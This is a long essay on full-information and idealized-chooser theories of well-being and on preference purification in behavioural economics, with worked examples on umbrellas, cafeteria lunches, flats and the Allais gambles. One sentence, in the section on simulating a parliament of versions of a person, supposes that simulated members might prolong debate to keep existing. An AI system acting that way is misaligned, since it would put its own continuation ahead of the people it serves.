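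A machine meant to help someone may not have time to tell them that they are mistaken. Yudkowsky gives the example of a person about to drink a glass of bleach, believing it is water. An accurate model of the person predicts that they will drink it. But if the model keeps the person's values separate from their beliefs, the machine can replace the beliefs with its own and run the model again. The modelled person then asks for water. Yudkowsky describes this as the basic paradigm of extrapolated volition.

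Replacing the beliefs only works if the model has separated them from the values correctly. A model with Ann's numbers and a model with Ben's both predict that someone will leave the umbrella at home, but they give opposite answers about whether to take it once the machine puts in the fact that it will rain. Watching the person's choices under many different forecasts would help distinguish the two, since Ann takes the umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 20% and Ben never does. This again assumes they believe the forecasts.

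### Learning what a life is like

Idealized-chooser definitions are mostly meant for large choices. Rosati opens with choices between a secular and a religious life, and between a life in the arts and one in business. People facing such choices lack a sense of how each life would feel from the inside. In defining the desirable, Sidgwick supposes that the person has "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of getting what they want. Sobel quotes this definition with approval.

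In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel had earlier argued that nobody could have such a forecast of every life open to them, because a person can evaluate some lives only by living them, and living one life can leave the person unable to experience another as they otherwise would have. In Sobel's example, someone who has already experienced several possible first kisses can't find out what another would have been like for a person who had never kissed anyone.

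An idealized chooser might live the lives one after another and remember them all, but then the first kiss in the second life wouldn't really be a first kiss. The chooser might instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel replies that suddenly remembering a life can be very unlike living it, especially for someone whose outlook has been shaped by memories of all the others. The process might also drive the chooser mad. We could stipulate that the chooser stays sane, but perhaps nobody still similar enough to the original person would stay sane.

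If the chooser does stay sane, they may have become so used to perfection that they think the ordinary person would be better off dead. Sobel also points out that a person's outlook changes over time, so idealizing them at 20 and at 50 may produce two advisers who disagree. Choosing one adviser looks arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a rule for weighing one against the other.

The online essay *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs Sobel's argument and finds that it assumes the judge of lives must never make a mistake. The essay objects that no moral theory could meet this standard. It cites the computer science result that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If a bomb is set to go off when a certain program stops, someone trying to do the right thing may be unable to work out whether it will ever go off. Once we let the judge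 make mistakes, it matters less that memories of a life are imperfect.

This is a good reply on the evidential reading, but on the constitutive reading, where the chooser's verdict makes one life better than another, it is harder to say what a mistake would be. One commenter on the essay offers a reply that works on both readings. If some well-informed versions of a person recommend life A and others recommend life B, perhaps neither life is better and they aren't equally good either. Some lives are plausibly incomparable in this way. But if the versions disagreed about most lives, the definition would provide little guidance on how to live.

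Some writers on machine ethics accept that Sobel's objections may be fatal to a definition of value, but think they are less serious for a method that a machine could use to estimate people's values. They suggest simulating many versions of a person, each developing along a different path, and letting them vote and trade as a parliament. Each version lives only one life, so none needs amnesia, and the parliament has a procedure for settling disagreements between the person at 20 and at 50. But no member has experienced the lives it votes against. If most paths lead to madness, most members of a randomly chosen parliament will be mad. Members might also pursue their own interests, for instance by prolonging the debate to keep existing.

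Yudkowsky thinks an adviser can judge a life without living it. He thinks the adviser should use an abstract model to predict what each life would be like, then judge those lives by the person's current values. He expects that if he were a heroin addict he would think heroin was absolutely great, but he doesn't want his adviser to treat this as a reason to give him heroin.

That seems right about heroin, but the same reasoning would seem to count against offering pineapple to Sobel's person who has never tasted it. In both cases the experience would create a desire the person doesn't have yet. Treating one desire as a discovery and the other as a corruption requires a judgement that more information about pineapple or heroin wouldn't provide. The person's current values might provide it, if they include a general liking for pleasant tastes and a horror of addiction. But then the adviser needs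 to know those values already, and can't find them by looking at what the person would want after the experience.

Yudkowsky also answers the worry that the chooser would think the ordinary person better off dead. People tend to judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their own position, and losses typically weigh about 2 to 2.5 times as much as gains of the same size. To someone used to perfection, an ordinary life would feel like an enormous loss. Yudkowsky would therefore convert the person's feelings about gains and losses into consistent values for outcomes before consulting the idealized self. This might well work, but it changes how the chooser evaluates lives as well as what the chooser knows about them.

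*Against utilitarianism* discusses a 2006 thesis by the philosopher Stephen Campbell, who keeps the amnesia but gives the judge an easier task. The judge relives two lives at a time and reports which felt more satisfying. A life scores 2 points for each win and 1 for each comparison too close to call. Suppose X and Y are too close to call, and so are Y and Z, but X clearly beats Z. Then X scores 3, Y scores 2 and Z scores 1, so the lives can be ranked even though the close calls aren't transitive. Campbell expects all competent judges to agree, since they would be reporting the same feelings, and suggests that even a lab rat might be able to make the comparisons by pressing levers.

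Campbell's judges agree because they no longer express preferences about how to live. He accepts that the most satisfying life open to someone might be a serial killer's, and that their idealized self might not want it for them. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* also abandons the idea that a person's preferences between two lives determine which is better. It holds that the answer depends on how people feel about a life while they are leading it. These may be good theories of well-being, but they don't use an idealized chooser.

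### Whether the informed self has authority

Even a perfectly informed adviser might give advice that the actual person has no reason to follow. Norlin illustrates Rosati's version of this objection with someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser has to empathize with her friends to understand how uncomfortable this makes them, but if she lacks empathy herself, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants. Similarly, a person who hates chocolate doesn't have to order it just because an imaginary version of her who is obsessed with chocolate would want her to.

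According to *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011), Rosati isn't sure how strong this objection is. She allows that the informed self needn't be the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as its standpoint addresses the concerns that led the actual person to seek advice. Norlin adds that whether real people would care about their advisers' wishes is an empirical question.

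Rosati's objection also assumes that nothing can be good for people unless they are capable of caring about it. Sarch (2011) rejects all five of her arguments for that principle. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, responds to a related complaint, that full-information theories identify people with their current motivations and so can't help them decide what kind of person to be. He argues that people's ideals are part of their motivations. The friend who lacks empathy may wish she had more, in which case she has a reason to listen to an adviser who has it.

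Rosati goes on to argue that the adviser is impossible. Unlike choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness requires a change of personality, because each life takes a certain kind of person to appreciate it fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that they had no personality of their own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that this adviser is hard to imagine, but doesn't show that there couldn't be one.

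A simpler way to escape the objection is to require less information. Norlin suggests defining full information as everything the person is capable of knowing. David Lewis requires only accurate powers of imagination, and the moral philosopher Bernard Williams only the absence of false beliefs, as Sobel points out. All these choosers seem possible, but they don't all make the same choices. Suppose Ann reasonably estimates a 10% chance of rain and leaves her umbrella at home. She has no false belief, so if it rains, she was still right by Williams's standard but wrong by the standard of full information.

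Two choosers could also differ even if they had the same information and reasoned without error. Shemmer imagines a fully informed self who converts to a religion. The facts permit the conversion but don't require it, so another equally informed and rational version of the person might not convert. The converted self wants the actual person to convert too, but it seems unreasonable for the actual person to do so for that reason alone.

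Shemmer also argues that Railton's definition works only if the informed self means well. John might want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but this desire reflects John's interests, not the neighbour's. Similarly, an informed self who wants leisure for himself and hard work for the actual self may just enjoy seeing him suffer. Faultless instrumental rationality wouldn't prevent this, because it would only help the informed self achieve his own aims. The definition also can't require him to be benevolent, because being benevolent means trying to promote someone's well-being, which is what the definition was supposed to explain.

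Shemmer proposes that the informed self should only give advice that could be justified, at least in principle, to someone the actual person has good reason to trust. This would rule out recommending the conversion. But Shemmer concludes that what remains doesn't match our ordinary idea of well-being, so anyone who accepts the definition has to give up some intuitions about what is good for people.

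### Reactions that aren't discoveries

In Loeb's opening examples, information clearly improves people's desires. A thirsty man stops wanting the liquid in a glass when he learns it is poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged changes their mind on learning that he is the defence attorney, not the accused. In each case, the new fact corrects a belief, and the desire that depended on it goes away.

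Full-information theories extend this to all the facts at once. They assume that we could improve what people know without changing the rest of their psychology, which Loeb argues is impossible. It would take many lifetimes to learn everything relevant, and going over the same facts repeatedly can make a person bored, bitter or indifferent. If Joe reads a leaflet about the cream cake a hundred times and loses interest in cake, he may finally appreciate what is in the cake, or he may just be tired of reading about it. Limiting the information to the science of a person's own time would shorten the task, but it would also make what is good for people depend implausibly on when they lived.

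*Against utilitarianism* replies that boredom is a human weakness, and that a sufficiently powerful mind needn't have it. Campbell's amnesia would similarly make each reading of the leaflet feel like the first. But somebody then has to decide which of Joe's reactions to remove. Removing his boredom seems harmless, but his disgust at the ingredients might be what he was supposed to learn from the leaflet.

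The umbrella example avoids this difficulty because learning that it will rain changes only p. Suppose that instead of just telling Ben it will rain, we also show him an hour of film of people walking home drenched, and L rises from 0.8c to 1.2c. Now he takes the umbrella. He may have realized how unpleasant it is to be wet, or the film may have frightened him out of a sensible indifference to the weather, but the inequality is the same in both cases.

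Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy would work something like the film. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, objects that the same facts can be represented in many ways, and that different representations can have different effects on what a person wants. He also points out that a person could know everything only if we altered their psychology considerably. Many different alterations would do, and each could leave the person with different desires. There may then be no single answer to what someone would want if they knew everything.

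Sobel's emphasis on accuracy partly answers this. A film that shows only the worst downpours gives Ben a false idea of an ordinary wet walk, so we can reject it without knowing what it will make him do. But two equally accurate descriptions can lead people to different choices. In a well-known example from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One treatment programme will save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. People tend to prefer the first programme when they read that it will save 200 people, and the second when they read that 400 will die under the first.

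### Order and wording among experts

Idealized-chooser definitions would be easier to defend if such effects faded as people became better informed. Professional philosophers are useful subjects for testing this, because many have studied the cases that psychologists use. The cases are also invented, so the description gives participants all the facts there are.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral scenarios in different orders. The scenarios tested whether it matters that a harm is intended rather than a side effect, that someone acts rather than fails to act, or that an outcome depends on luck. The order changed all three groups' judgements by similar amounts. It also substantially affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, which adds to the doubts about using people's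 own standards to choose an idealization.

*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) describes a second experiment, which compared philosophers with academics from other fields. It used a version of the disease problem and the "trolley problem", which asks whether it is permissible to kill one person to save several others from a runaway trolley. Wording and order both substantially affected the philosophers' judgments, and the philosophers were no less susceptible than the other academics. Making some participants wait before answering, and encouraging them to consider different versions or descriptions of the scenario, didn't reduce these effects.

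*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, says that the order effects remain after controlling for self-reported expertise and familiarity with the cases, and that later studies have confirmed them. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* found a similar pattern when participants decided whether to grant applications in two legal cases, one involving MS and one depression. Participants who saw the MS case first generally found it acceptable, while those who had already considered the depression case generally found the MS case unacceptable and tended to refuse the application. Judgements of the depression case hardly depended on the order.

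These experiments are about moral and legal judgements, and people may be steadier when they choose a career or a lunch for themselves. A philosopher who has thought about trolley problems for years is also nothing like SuperReasoner. But the results do count against the idea that order and wording matter only because people are missing some fact or haven't stopped to think.

The participants may not have been careless. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* discusses two philosophers who cite Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments as evidence that people revise their moral opinions to make them consistent. On that interpretation, someone who has just refused one application refuses a similar one because they want to treat like cases alike. If so, making the chooser care more about consistency could make order matter more, because the first case would influence all the others more strongly.

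An experimenter can at least vary the order of presentation, as Sobel's ice cream tester does, and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, nobody needs to decide which order is correct. But *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* found that order effects are especially noticeable when the judgement is difficult. Suppose half of a hundred fully informed Joes heard about the religious life first and chose it, and the other half heard about the secular life first and chose that. The tester would have an even split and no further facts to give them.

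## Correcting how the chooser reasons

When a hundred fully informed Joes split evenly between a religious and a secular life, according to which they heard about first, more facts won't make them agree. Better reasoning might, and most idealizations include it. The cafeteria director can conclude that Joe values fruit more than cake only if an idealized Joe would take the fruit under both layouts. If perfect reasoning guaranteed this consistency, the rational-planner assumption would follow from the definition. But if a perfect reasoner's choice could still depend on the layout, anyone who relies on the assumption has added it to the definition.

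### Two prices for one mug

Infante and colleagues begin with an experiment on coffee mugs that Kahneman, Thaler and the economist Jack Knetsch published in 1990. Some students said, for each of a range of sums, whether they would rather have a mug or the money. Others received a mug as a gift and said whether they would sell it back for each of the same sums. Everyone could leave with either a mug or the money, but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers, probably because selling a mug feels like a loss.

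Being handed the mug first doesn't seem a good reason to value it more than twice as highly, but it is much harder to say whether the sellers' $7.12 is too high or the choosers' $3.12 is too low. Suppose one student has both valuations, depending on how we ask, and we have to decide whether she would be better off with the mug or with $5. She values the mug at more than $5 as a seller and less than $5 as a chooser, so her two valuations favour different answers.

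Averaging her two valuations doesn't settle it either, because the result depends on the kind of average. Their ordinary average is $5.12, which favours the mug, but their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is $4.71, which favours the money. Choosing between them requires a view about her planner: the ordinary average makes sense if the wording of the question adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and the geometric mean if it multiplies or divides by a fixed factor.

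Hunger raises the same difficulty. Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked workers to choose a free snack for delivery at a set time a week later. For any given delivery time, workers were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack, such as a Mars bar, if they decided in the late afternoon than if they decided after lunch. Today's hunger is a poor reason for choosing next week's snack, but we can't infer from this whether the unhealthy choice or the healthy one was the mistake.

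Some inconsistencies are easier to judge. Energy suppliers may sell exactly the same product under different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest one for the amount they use. We can call this a mistake because people would rather pay less for the same thing. Prices therefore give us a way to rank the tariffs that doesn't depend on what customers think, which we don't have for an apple and a Mars bar.

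### The inner rational agent

Economists who purify preferences assume that people have consistent preferences, which errors obscure. Infante and colleagues argue that this treats a person as an "inner rational agent" trapped in a psychological shell. In this model, the agent depends on the shell to supply information, do complicated calculations and carry out decisions, and inattention, limited intelligence and weak self-control are faults in the shell. Purifying someone's preferences means working out what the agent would have done without these faults.

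Infante and colleagues are surprised that behavioural economists think this way, because behavioural economics grew out of the discovery that people's mental processes don't necessarily produce rational choices. Kahneman pointed out that consistent choices therefore need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do. The purifiers explain only the inconsistent ones and take consistency for granted.

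Purifiers could try to identify the agent with System 2, which is slow and reflective, and the shell with System 1, which is fast and automatic. But System 1 evolved first, so it should be able to produce fairly successful behaviour by itself. System 2 may have evolved mainly to help when System 1 gets into difficulty, in which case there is no obvious reason to expect it to have a full set of consistent preferences of its own. This evolutionary account is speculative, but the burden is on purifiers to show that System 2 has such preferences.

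In their reply to Hausman, *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) accept that few economists would say they believe in a little person inside the skull. They explain that the inner agent is only an assumed capacity to form context-independent judgements by error-free reasoning. They object that we have no general reason to think people have this capacity.

### SuperReasoner at the counter

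SuperReasoner has all of Joe's feelings but none of his limitations. If freedom from error were enough to make his choices consistent, he would choose the same lunch under both layouts. Infante and colleagues give two arguments that he might not.

One argument comes from the game theorist Michael Bacharach. Joe may see his choice as one between "the cake at the front" and "the apple at the back" on some days, and between "the apple at the front" and "the cake at the back" on others. His choices conflict only if we count the cake at the front and the cake at the back as the same thing, and decision theory has no rule for when two things count as the same. So a SuperReasoner who was rational only in the decision theorist's sense could value being at the front.

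Hausman's account of rationality is stricter. He defines a preference as a judgement about which option is better, made after considering everything relevant. If display order is irrelevant, SuperReasoner can't judge the cake better when it is in front and worse when it isn't. Infante and colleagues grant this, but then suppose that he can't reach a judgement at all. He knows exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much pleasure the cake would give him. He could calculate which is better if some formula combined the two, but Infante and colleagues know of no argument that such a formula exists.

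The idealized chooser feels the same pull towards the front item as Joe does. He could use Gandhi's self-control to resist the cake if he had concluded that fruit was better, but without that conclusion he has no reason to resist. Infante and colleagues argue that he would break no principle of sound reasoning by taking the front item.

SuperReasoner may not be indifferent between the dishes. Someone who is exactly indifferent will take whichever dish comes with an extra penny, but SuperReasoner might, like Joe, pay a small premium for the one in front. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, also distinguishes indifference from having no settled ranking. Suppose someone is comparing a small flat near open country with flats of various sizes in a building near her work, and is sure that the largest of these is better than the flat near the country. Expected utility theory, the standard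 theory of rational choice under risk, implies that there is an exact size at which the flats near work become better, but her actual desires may not determine one.

This is a problem for the read-off rule, because a reward function gives every option a number and so can't leave two options unranked. If the function can refer to position, the rule implies that SuperReasoner values a dish for being in front, which he would deny. If the function can refer only to the dishes, it can fit his choices only by giving cake and fruit the same number, and the premium he pays rules that out.

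If a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner has to fill the gaps with preferences that no reason supports. He might, for example, toss a coin once and always choose fruit afterwards. His choices would be consistent, but the director could not discover how the imaginary coin landed. Infante and colleagues think such a preference would be latent in Joe "only in the most tenuous sense".

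The usual argument for consistency is that circular preferences can cost people money. Infante and colleagues reply that people can avoid such losses without a complete ranking. A person who never trades what she has, for example, never loses money this way. But no fixed ranking of goods explains her behaviour, since what she keeps depends entirely on what she started with.

### Joe in front of the mirror

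Hausman thinks we can sometimes work out a purified preference without postulating an inner agent. He imagines someone who generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Health and appearance evidently matter more to him than the pleasure of sweets, so we can infer that he would prefer fruit to sweets if his reasoning were free of flaws.

In their reply, Infante and colleagues fill in the story differently. Their Joe cares about his health and appearance, but also about small pleasures such as a creamy cake when he is hungry. He thinks it is good to stick to resolutions, but also that life should have some room for spontaneity. In the cafeteria, with the cake in full view, he weighs these concerns and takes the cake. Later, when he is no longer hungry and sees his waistline in a mirror, he deeply regrets it. But if he had brought too little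 money for the cake and had to eat the cheaper fruit, he might have regretted that instead.

One economist privately suggested deciding which of Joe's views to believe by asking him which context best represents his true self. Infante and colleagues answer that if Joe's view of what matters in life depends on the context, his view of his true self probably does too. The same difficulty arose when we used people's own standards to choose how to idealize them.

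Hausman's inference seems reasonable for the person he describes, who regrets the cake and apparently never regrets the fruit. Infante and colleagues change the example and don't offer evidence about how many people are like their Joe. But they show that regret is evidence of a mistake only if the person consistently regrets the same choice. Even then, Hausman has to assume that Joe judges better in front of the mirror than at the counter.

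*Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2020) suggests another way of thinking about Joe, based on his values and plans. A resolute chooser chooses according to a plan. If Joe has planned to eat fruit because he values his health, the director has a reason to favour the fruit that doesn't depend on the display. The paper doesn't claim that values-based preferences apply to every choice. They would help less with the Joe who values spontaneity, because he also has to decide whether to keep to the plan at lunch today.

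Hausman also suggests running experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues object that it is often unclear which presentation is unbiased. To find out which of two options someone prefers, we could ask her to choose between them or ask how much money each is worth to her. Neither method is obviously biased, but for some kinds of options they give systematically different results, an effect psychologists call *preference reversal*. Choosing and pricing seem to involve different mental operations, and we cannot tell from her answers which method reveals her true preference.

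### Coherence without correct reasoning

Defenders of purification can also avoid the inner agent by making no claim about how people reason. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, likewise rejects the objection from inner agents. One possible defence distinguishes *procedural rationality*, which means having formed one's attitudes by a correct reasoning process, from *structural rationality*, which requires only coherence. The inner agent is procedurally rational, but if purification requires only structural rationality, nobody has to find a process inside Joe that would have produced the right preferences.

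The two kinds of rationality can conflict. Suppose a billionaire offers you enough money to save humanity if you believe that *p* is true, that *p* implies *q*, and that *q* is false. Good reasoning might lead you to adopt all three beliefs if you could, but they would still be incoherent. Conversely, you could become coherent without any reasoning of your own if a friend pointed out where your attitudes clashed and told you how to fix them.

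On this approach, Joe's purified preferences are those of a structurally rational version of him whose attitudes are otherwise as close as possible to his own. Suppose he intends to stay healthy, believes he must choose fruit to do so, and knows the choice is up to him, but intends to have cake. Structural rationality requires people to intend whatever they believe is necessary to achieve their ends. Replacing his intention to have cake with an intention to have fruit makes him coherent, and we reach Hausman's verdict without assuming an inner agent.

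But we could also make Joe coherent by removing his intention to stay healthy. That also takes only one change, and the resulting Joe eats cake with a clear conscience. The two coherent versions of Joe are about equally close to the real one, yet they would give the director opposite advice. A defender could reply that dropping the intention to stay healthy would create conflicts elsewhere, for instance with Joe's plans to exercise. This may well be true of Joe, but such conflicts won't always show which coherent version is closer to the real person.

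Thoma has an example in which the tie is exact. Someone is choosing between three flats:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

She compares them two at a time and prefers whichever is better in more respects. D beats C on size and commute, E beats D on size and nature, and C beats E on commute and nature, so her preferences go round in a circle. Reversing any one of them makes the other two consistent with it:

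| Preference reversed | Resulting ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| D over C | C, E, D |
| E over D | D, C, E |
| C over E | E, D, C |

Each repair changes one preference and makes a different flat the best choice. To choose a repair, we would have to know which of her three comparisons matters most to her. She may have no view on this, or her view may depend on whether she has just had an annoying commute.

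We could try to make closeness more exact by deciding how much each kind of change counts. A deeply held value should presumably count for more than a passing desire. But the choice of a measure can determine the answer, just as the choice of an idealization could. Let A be a person's actual, incoherent set of attitudes and let B be any coherent set we like. Define the distance between A and B as 1, and the distance between any other two different sets as 2:

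$$d(A, B) = d(B, A) = 1, \qquad d(X, Y) = 2 \text{ for every other pair } X \neq Y$$

This measure satisfies the usual mathematical conditions for a distance. In particular, going from one set to another through a third is never shorter than going directly, because any such detour has a length of at least 2. By this measure, B is the coherent set closest to A. So for any coherent attitudes, there is a measure on which they are the person's purified attitudes. Most such measures would be absurd, but explaining why requires more than coherence.

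Outside evidence could break a tie between the two coherent Joes. Health is generally good for people, so the director might favour the Joe who keeps his intention to stay healthy. She could still give more weight to preferences than to this generalization, and let a perfectly coherent cake-lover have cake. But she can only break ties this way on the evidential reading of the definition. On the constitutive reading, nothing beyond the two Joes' preferences could settle a disagreement between them.

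Her conclusion could also soon stop being true. If Joe eats the cake today and this strengthens his taste for it, he may stop caring about his health. His attitudes would then already be coherent, so the closest coherent version of him would be Joe himself. The director could have been right to recommend fruit before lunch, even if cake became the right recommendation afterward.

### Having to be precise

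Thoma is willing to assume that expected utility theory is the correct theory of rationality, and that people ought to have precise and consistent preferences. But she argues that this doesn't mean we can measure their welfare precisely now. Rationality may require people to settle on some consistent ranking without requiring any particular one. She calls overlooking this the *precision fallacy*. Until people settle on a ranking, what is in their interests may be indeterminate.

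Vague desires are one source of the problem. Imagine a long row of flats that differ only in their fixtures. The first is clearly tacky and the last is clearly tasteful, but each is so similar to its neighbour that nobody would call one tasteful and the other not. Someone who cares only whether a flat is tasteful will be indifferent between every two neighbours, but will prefer the last flat to the first. Expected utility theory doesn't allow this, so she must prefer one flat to its neighbour somewhere along the row, even though her desire for a tasteful flat doesn't determine where.

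This requirement might mean that she should replace her vague desire with a more exact one, or that she can keep the vague desire as long as she picks an arbitrary dividing line and sticks to it. Economists who only want to help people pursue their own ends should prefer the second interpretation, since the first implies that she has the wrong ends. But then they can't know where her line is until she has drawn it.

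Sometimes an inconsistency is a sign of error, as when a person acts against their own better judgement, but Thoma thinks it implausible that all inconsistencies are like this. A post on the LSE blog similarly suggests that our surroundings may lead us to balance the things we care about in different but equally permissible ways, so inconsistency may not involve any mistake. There would need to be specific grounds for suspecting one, such as a false belief.

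Philosophers disagree about whether better reasoning could settle people's ends as well as their means. On the *instrumental* view, which fits Railton's emphasis on instrumental rationality, it couldn't, so two people who want different things can both reason perfectly. The philosopher Michael Smith claims instead that fully rational agents would converge in what they desire. If he is right, the director doesn't need to worry about having several coherent Joes, because any differences between them would mean that at least one was not yet fully rational.

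Fully rational people could converge on what each person should do even when tastes differ. They could agree that somebody with Joe's tastes should have cake and somebody with other tastes should have fruit. But coherence doesn't seem enough to produce this agreement. The three repaired rankings of the flats are all coherent, and none gives the person who holds it a reason to adopt another. Convergence would therefore require a stronger standard of rationality, one that counts some coherent sets of ends as better than others. Such a standard makes it less clear that the result depends on *Joe's* motivations, and that dependence was one of the main attractions of idealizing him.

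### Savage changes his mind

If we can't tell which of someone's choices was the mistake, we could show them the conflict and let them decide. Leonard Savage did this with his own choices. The economist Maurice Allais had presented him with two decisions between gambles. Infante and colleagues describe how Savage later rewrote the gambles as draws from a hundred lottery tickets:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
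|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Asked to choose between Gambles 1 and 2, Savage preferred 1, which makes him rich for certain. Asked to choose between 3 and 4, he preferred 4. Many people make the same choices, but they violate Savage's own axioms. To see why, set the utility of winning nothing at 0, the utility of $500,000 at 1, and the utility of $2,500,000 at *v*. Gamble 1 then has a higher expected utility than Gamble 2 if

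$$1 > 0.1v + 0.89, \quad \text{that is, if } v < 1.1$$

And Gamble 3 has a higher expected utility than Gamble 4 if

$$0.11 > 0.1v, \quad \text{that is, if } v < 1.1$$

So someone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 should also prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. As the table shows, the two gambles in each decision pay the same if one of tickets 12 to 100 is drawn, so only the first eleven tickets can matter. On those tickets, Gamble 1 pays the same as Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 pays the same as Gamble 4.

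Savage therefore asked himself whether he would give up a guaranteed $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of winning $2,500,000. He found he wouldn't, so he switched his preference from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. It seemed to him that he had "corrected an error", though he admitted that he still felt an intuitive attraction to his original preferences.

Savage could equally have obeyed the axioms by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. The axioms require only that *v* be on the same side of 1.1 in both decisions, whichever side that is. He decided between the two options by considering a third choice, about which he happened to feel more confident. Savage himself said that such cases call for reflection more than deduction, and Infante and colleagues don't object to his reasoning this way. But they see no reason to think that his particular series of reflections led to the uniquely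 correct answer. Thoma adds that one way of resolving the conflict is more risk-averse than the other, and that often no psychological fact about a person determines which is truer to them.

Savage's change of mind shows that, on reflection, he cared more about his axioms than about one of his preferences. This is a reason to include the axioms in an idealization of Savage, since he endorsed them himself. His change of mind doesn't show that he had preferred Gamble 3 all along, or that someone who didn't share his commitment to the axioms should make the same change.

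The distinction matters in medicine, where a doctor may have to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient based on the patient's earlier survey answers. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker, whose work Infante and colleagues discuss, suggest avoiding contradictory answers by interviewing people face to face and asking them to reconsider. They attribute the contradictions to imperfect ways of measuring people's values. But a patient might have had no settled view about, say, how much pain a longer life was worth, and might have formed one during the interview. The doctor could still reasonably act on that view, because it is now the patient's own. It would be much riskier to assume that patients who weren't interviewed would have formed the same view.

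A good test of revision would let people change either of their conflicting choices, or neither, and would show different people different but equally accurate comparisons of the options. Suppose most people who saw Savage's table ended up preferring Gambles 1 and 3, while most who saw another comparison ended up preferring 2 and 4. Both groups would now be consistent, but the method of correction would have determined what they wanted. If most people in both groups ended up with the same preferences, this would be much better evidence that the correction had revealed preferences they already had.

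Some people would presumably keep their conflicting choices even after they understood the axiom. Savage might say they were still reasoning badly, and they might answer that reason doesn't require the axiom. Their refusal makes it harder to justify correcting them by appeal to their own standards, though it doesn't prove the axiom wrong.

### Which conditions to keep

*Preference Purification in Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, 2022) describes the difficulty as a conflict between four axioms about choice and welfare. A later article, *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* (Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, 2026), treats three of them as values an economist may hold and the other as a condition on people's behaviour. A *context* here is any feature, such as display order, that influences a choice but that the economist considers irrelevant to welfare.

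| Condition | What it requires | What it implies about Joe |
|---|---|---|
| Normative individualism | An option is better only if the person chooses it in at least one context, and it is better if they choose it in every context | No verdict, since he chooses each dish under one layout |
| Behavioural context-independence | The person makes the same choice in every context | False of Joe |
| Normative context-independence | The same option is better in every context | One ranking of the dishes holds under both layouts, but the condition doesn't say which |
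| Consumer sovereignty | In each context, the option that the person chooses is better | Cake is better when it is in front, and fruit when it is in front |

If a person makes the same choice in every context, normative individualism implies that this choice is always better for them, and all four conditions hold. Traditional economists could therefore accept all four. Joe's choices vary with context, so consumer sovereignty gives him two rankings, but normative context-independence allows only one. An economist has to give up one of these two conditions or decline to judge.

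This conflict follows easily from the conditions. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* (2022) concludes from it that a general strategy for inferring true preferences from incoherent ones "might be impossible" to find. The more serious problem for the cafeteria director is that giving up consumer sovereignty isn't enough to settle which dish is better. Normative individualism and normative context-independence are compatible with both "fruit is better" and "cake is better", as one would expect given the symmetry between the dishes.

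Economists have responded in different ways. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel would judge only between options that a person ranks the same way in every context, perhaps after discarding choices made while confused or inattentive. They may therefore be unable to judge between Joe's options. Robert Sugden, one of the critics of the inner agent, keeps consumer sovereignty and wants institutions to give people opportunities instead of trying to satisfy their preferences. This means he doesn't need to identify anyone's mistakes, but he can't easily object when a shop manipulates its customers or an addict wants to stop and can't. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev propose a weaker version of consumer sovereignty, "consumer autonomy", which is meant to allow for people's mistakes without defining their welfare in advance.

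Whichever condition economists keep, they must also decide which features of a choice count as context. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev give the example of a politician who hires a team to boost his visibility on social media, which sways a voter without the voter knowing it. An economist might treat the visibility as irrelevant but the manipulation as relevant, since it suggests that the politician can't be trusted. But the voter might regard the manipulation as ordinary campaigning. If so, the economist who "corrects" his vote is replacing the voter's political judgement with her own.

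Infante and colleagues would accept a more modest kind of purification, which they call *regularisation*. Economists modelling unemployment may have to assign every job seeker a single home, though some have two and others have none, but they don't claim to have discovered where each person truly lives. Similarly, if the director needs a consistent customer to plan her menus, she could treat Joe as someone who prefers fruit, but she couldn't tell him that he had really wanted the fruit.

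## Estimating idealized choices from data

Nobody can observe the choices of an idealized chooser such as SuperReasoner, so they have to be estimated from what real people do. Economists and machine-learning researchers have tried several methods. Each uses something observable as a proxy for the idealized chooser and relies on an assumption that plays the same role as the rational planner in the definition.

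| Data | Stand-in for the idealized chooser | Result | Assumption about the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices of experts and non-experts | The experts | The share of non-experts' choices that are mistakes | Experts choose well, and non-experts share their tastes |
| One person's choices in many contexts | The same person, wherever those choices agree | A partial ranking | What a person always chooses is better for them |
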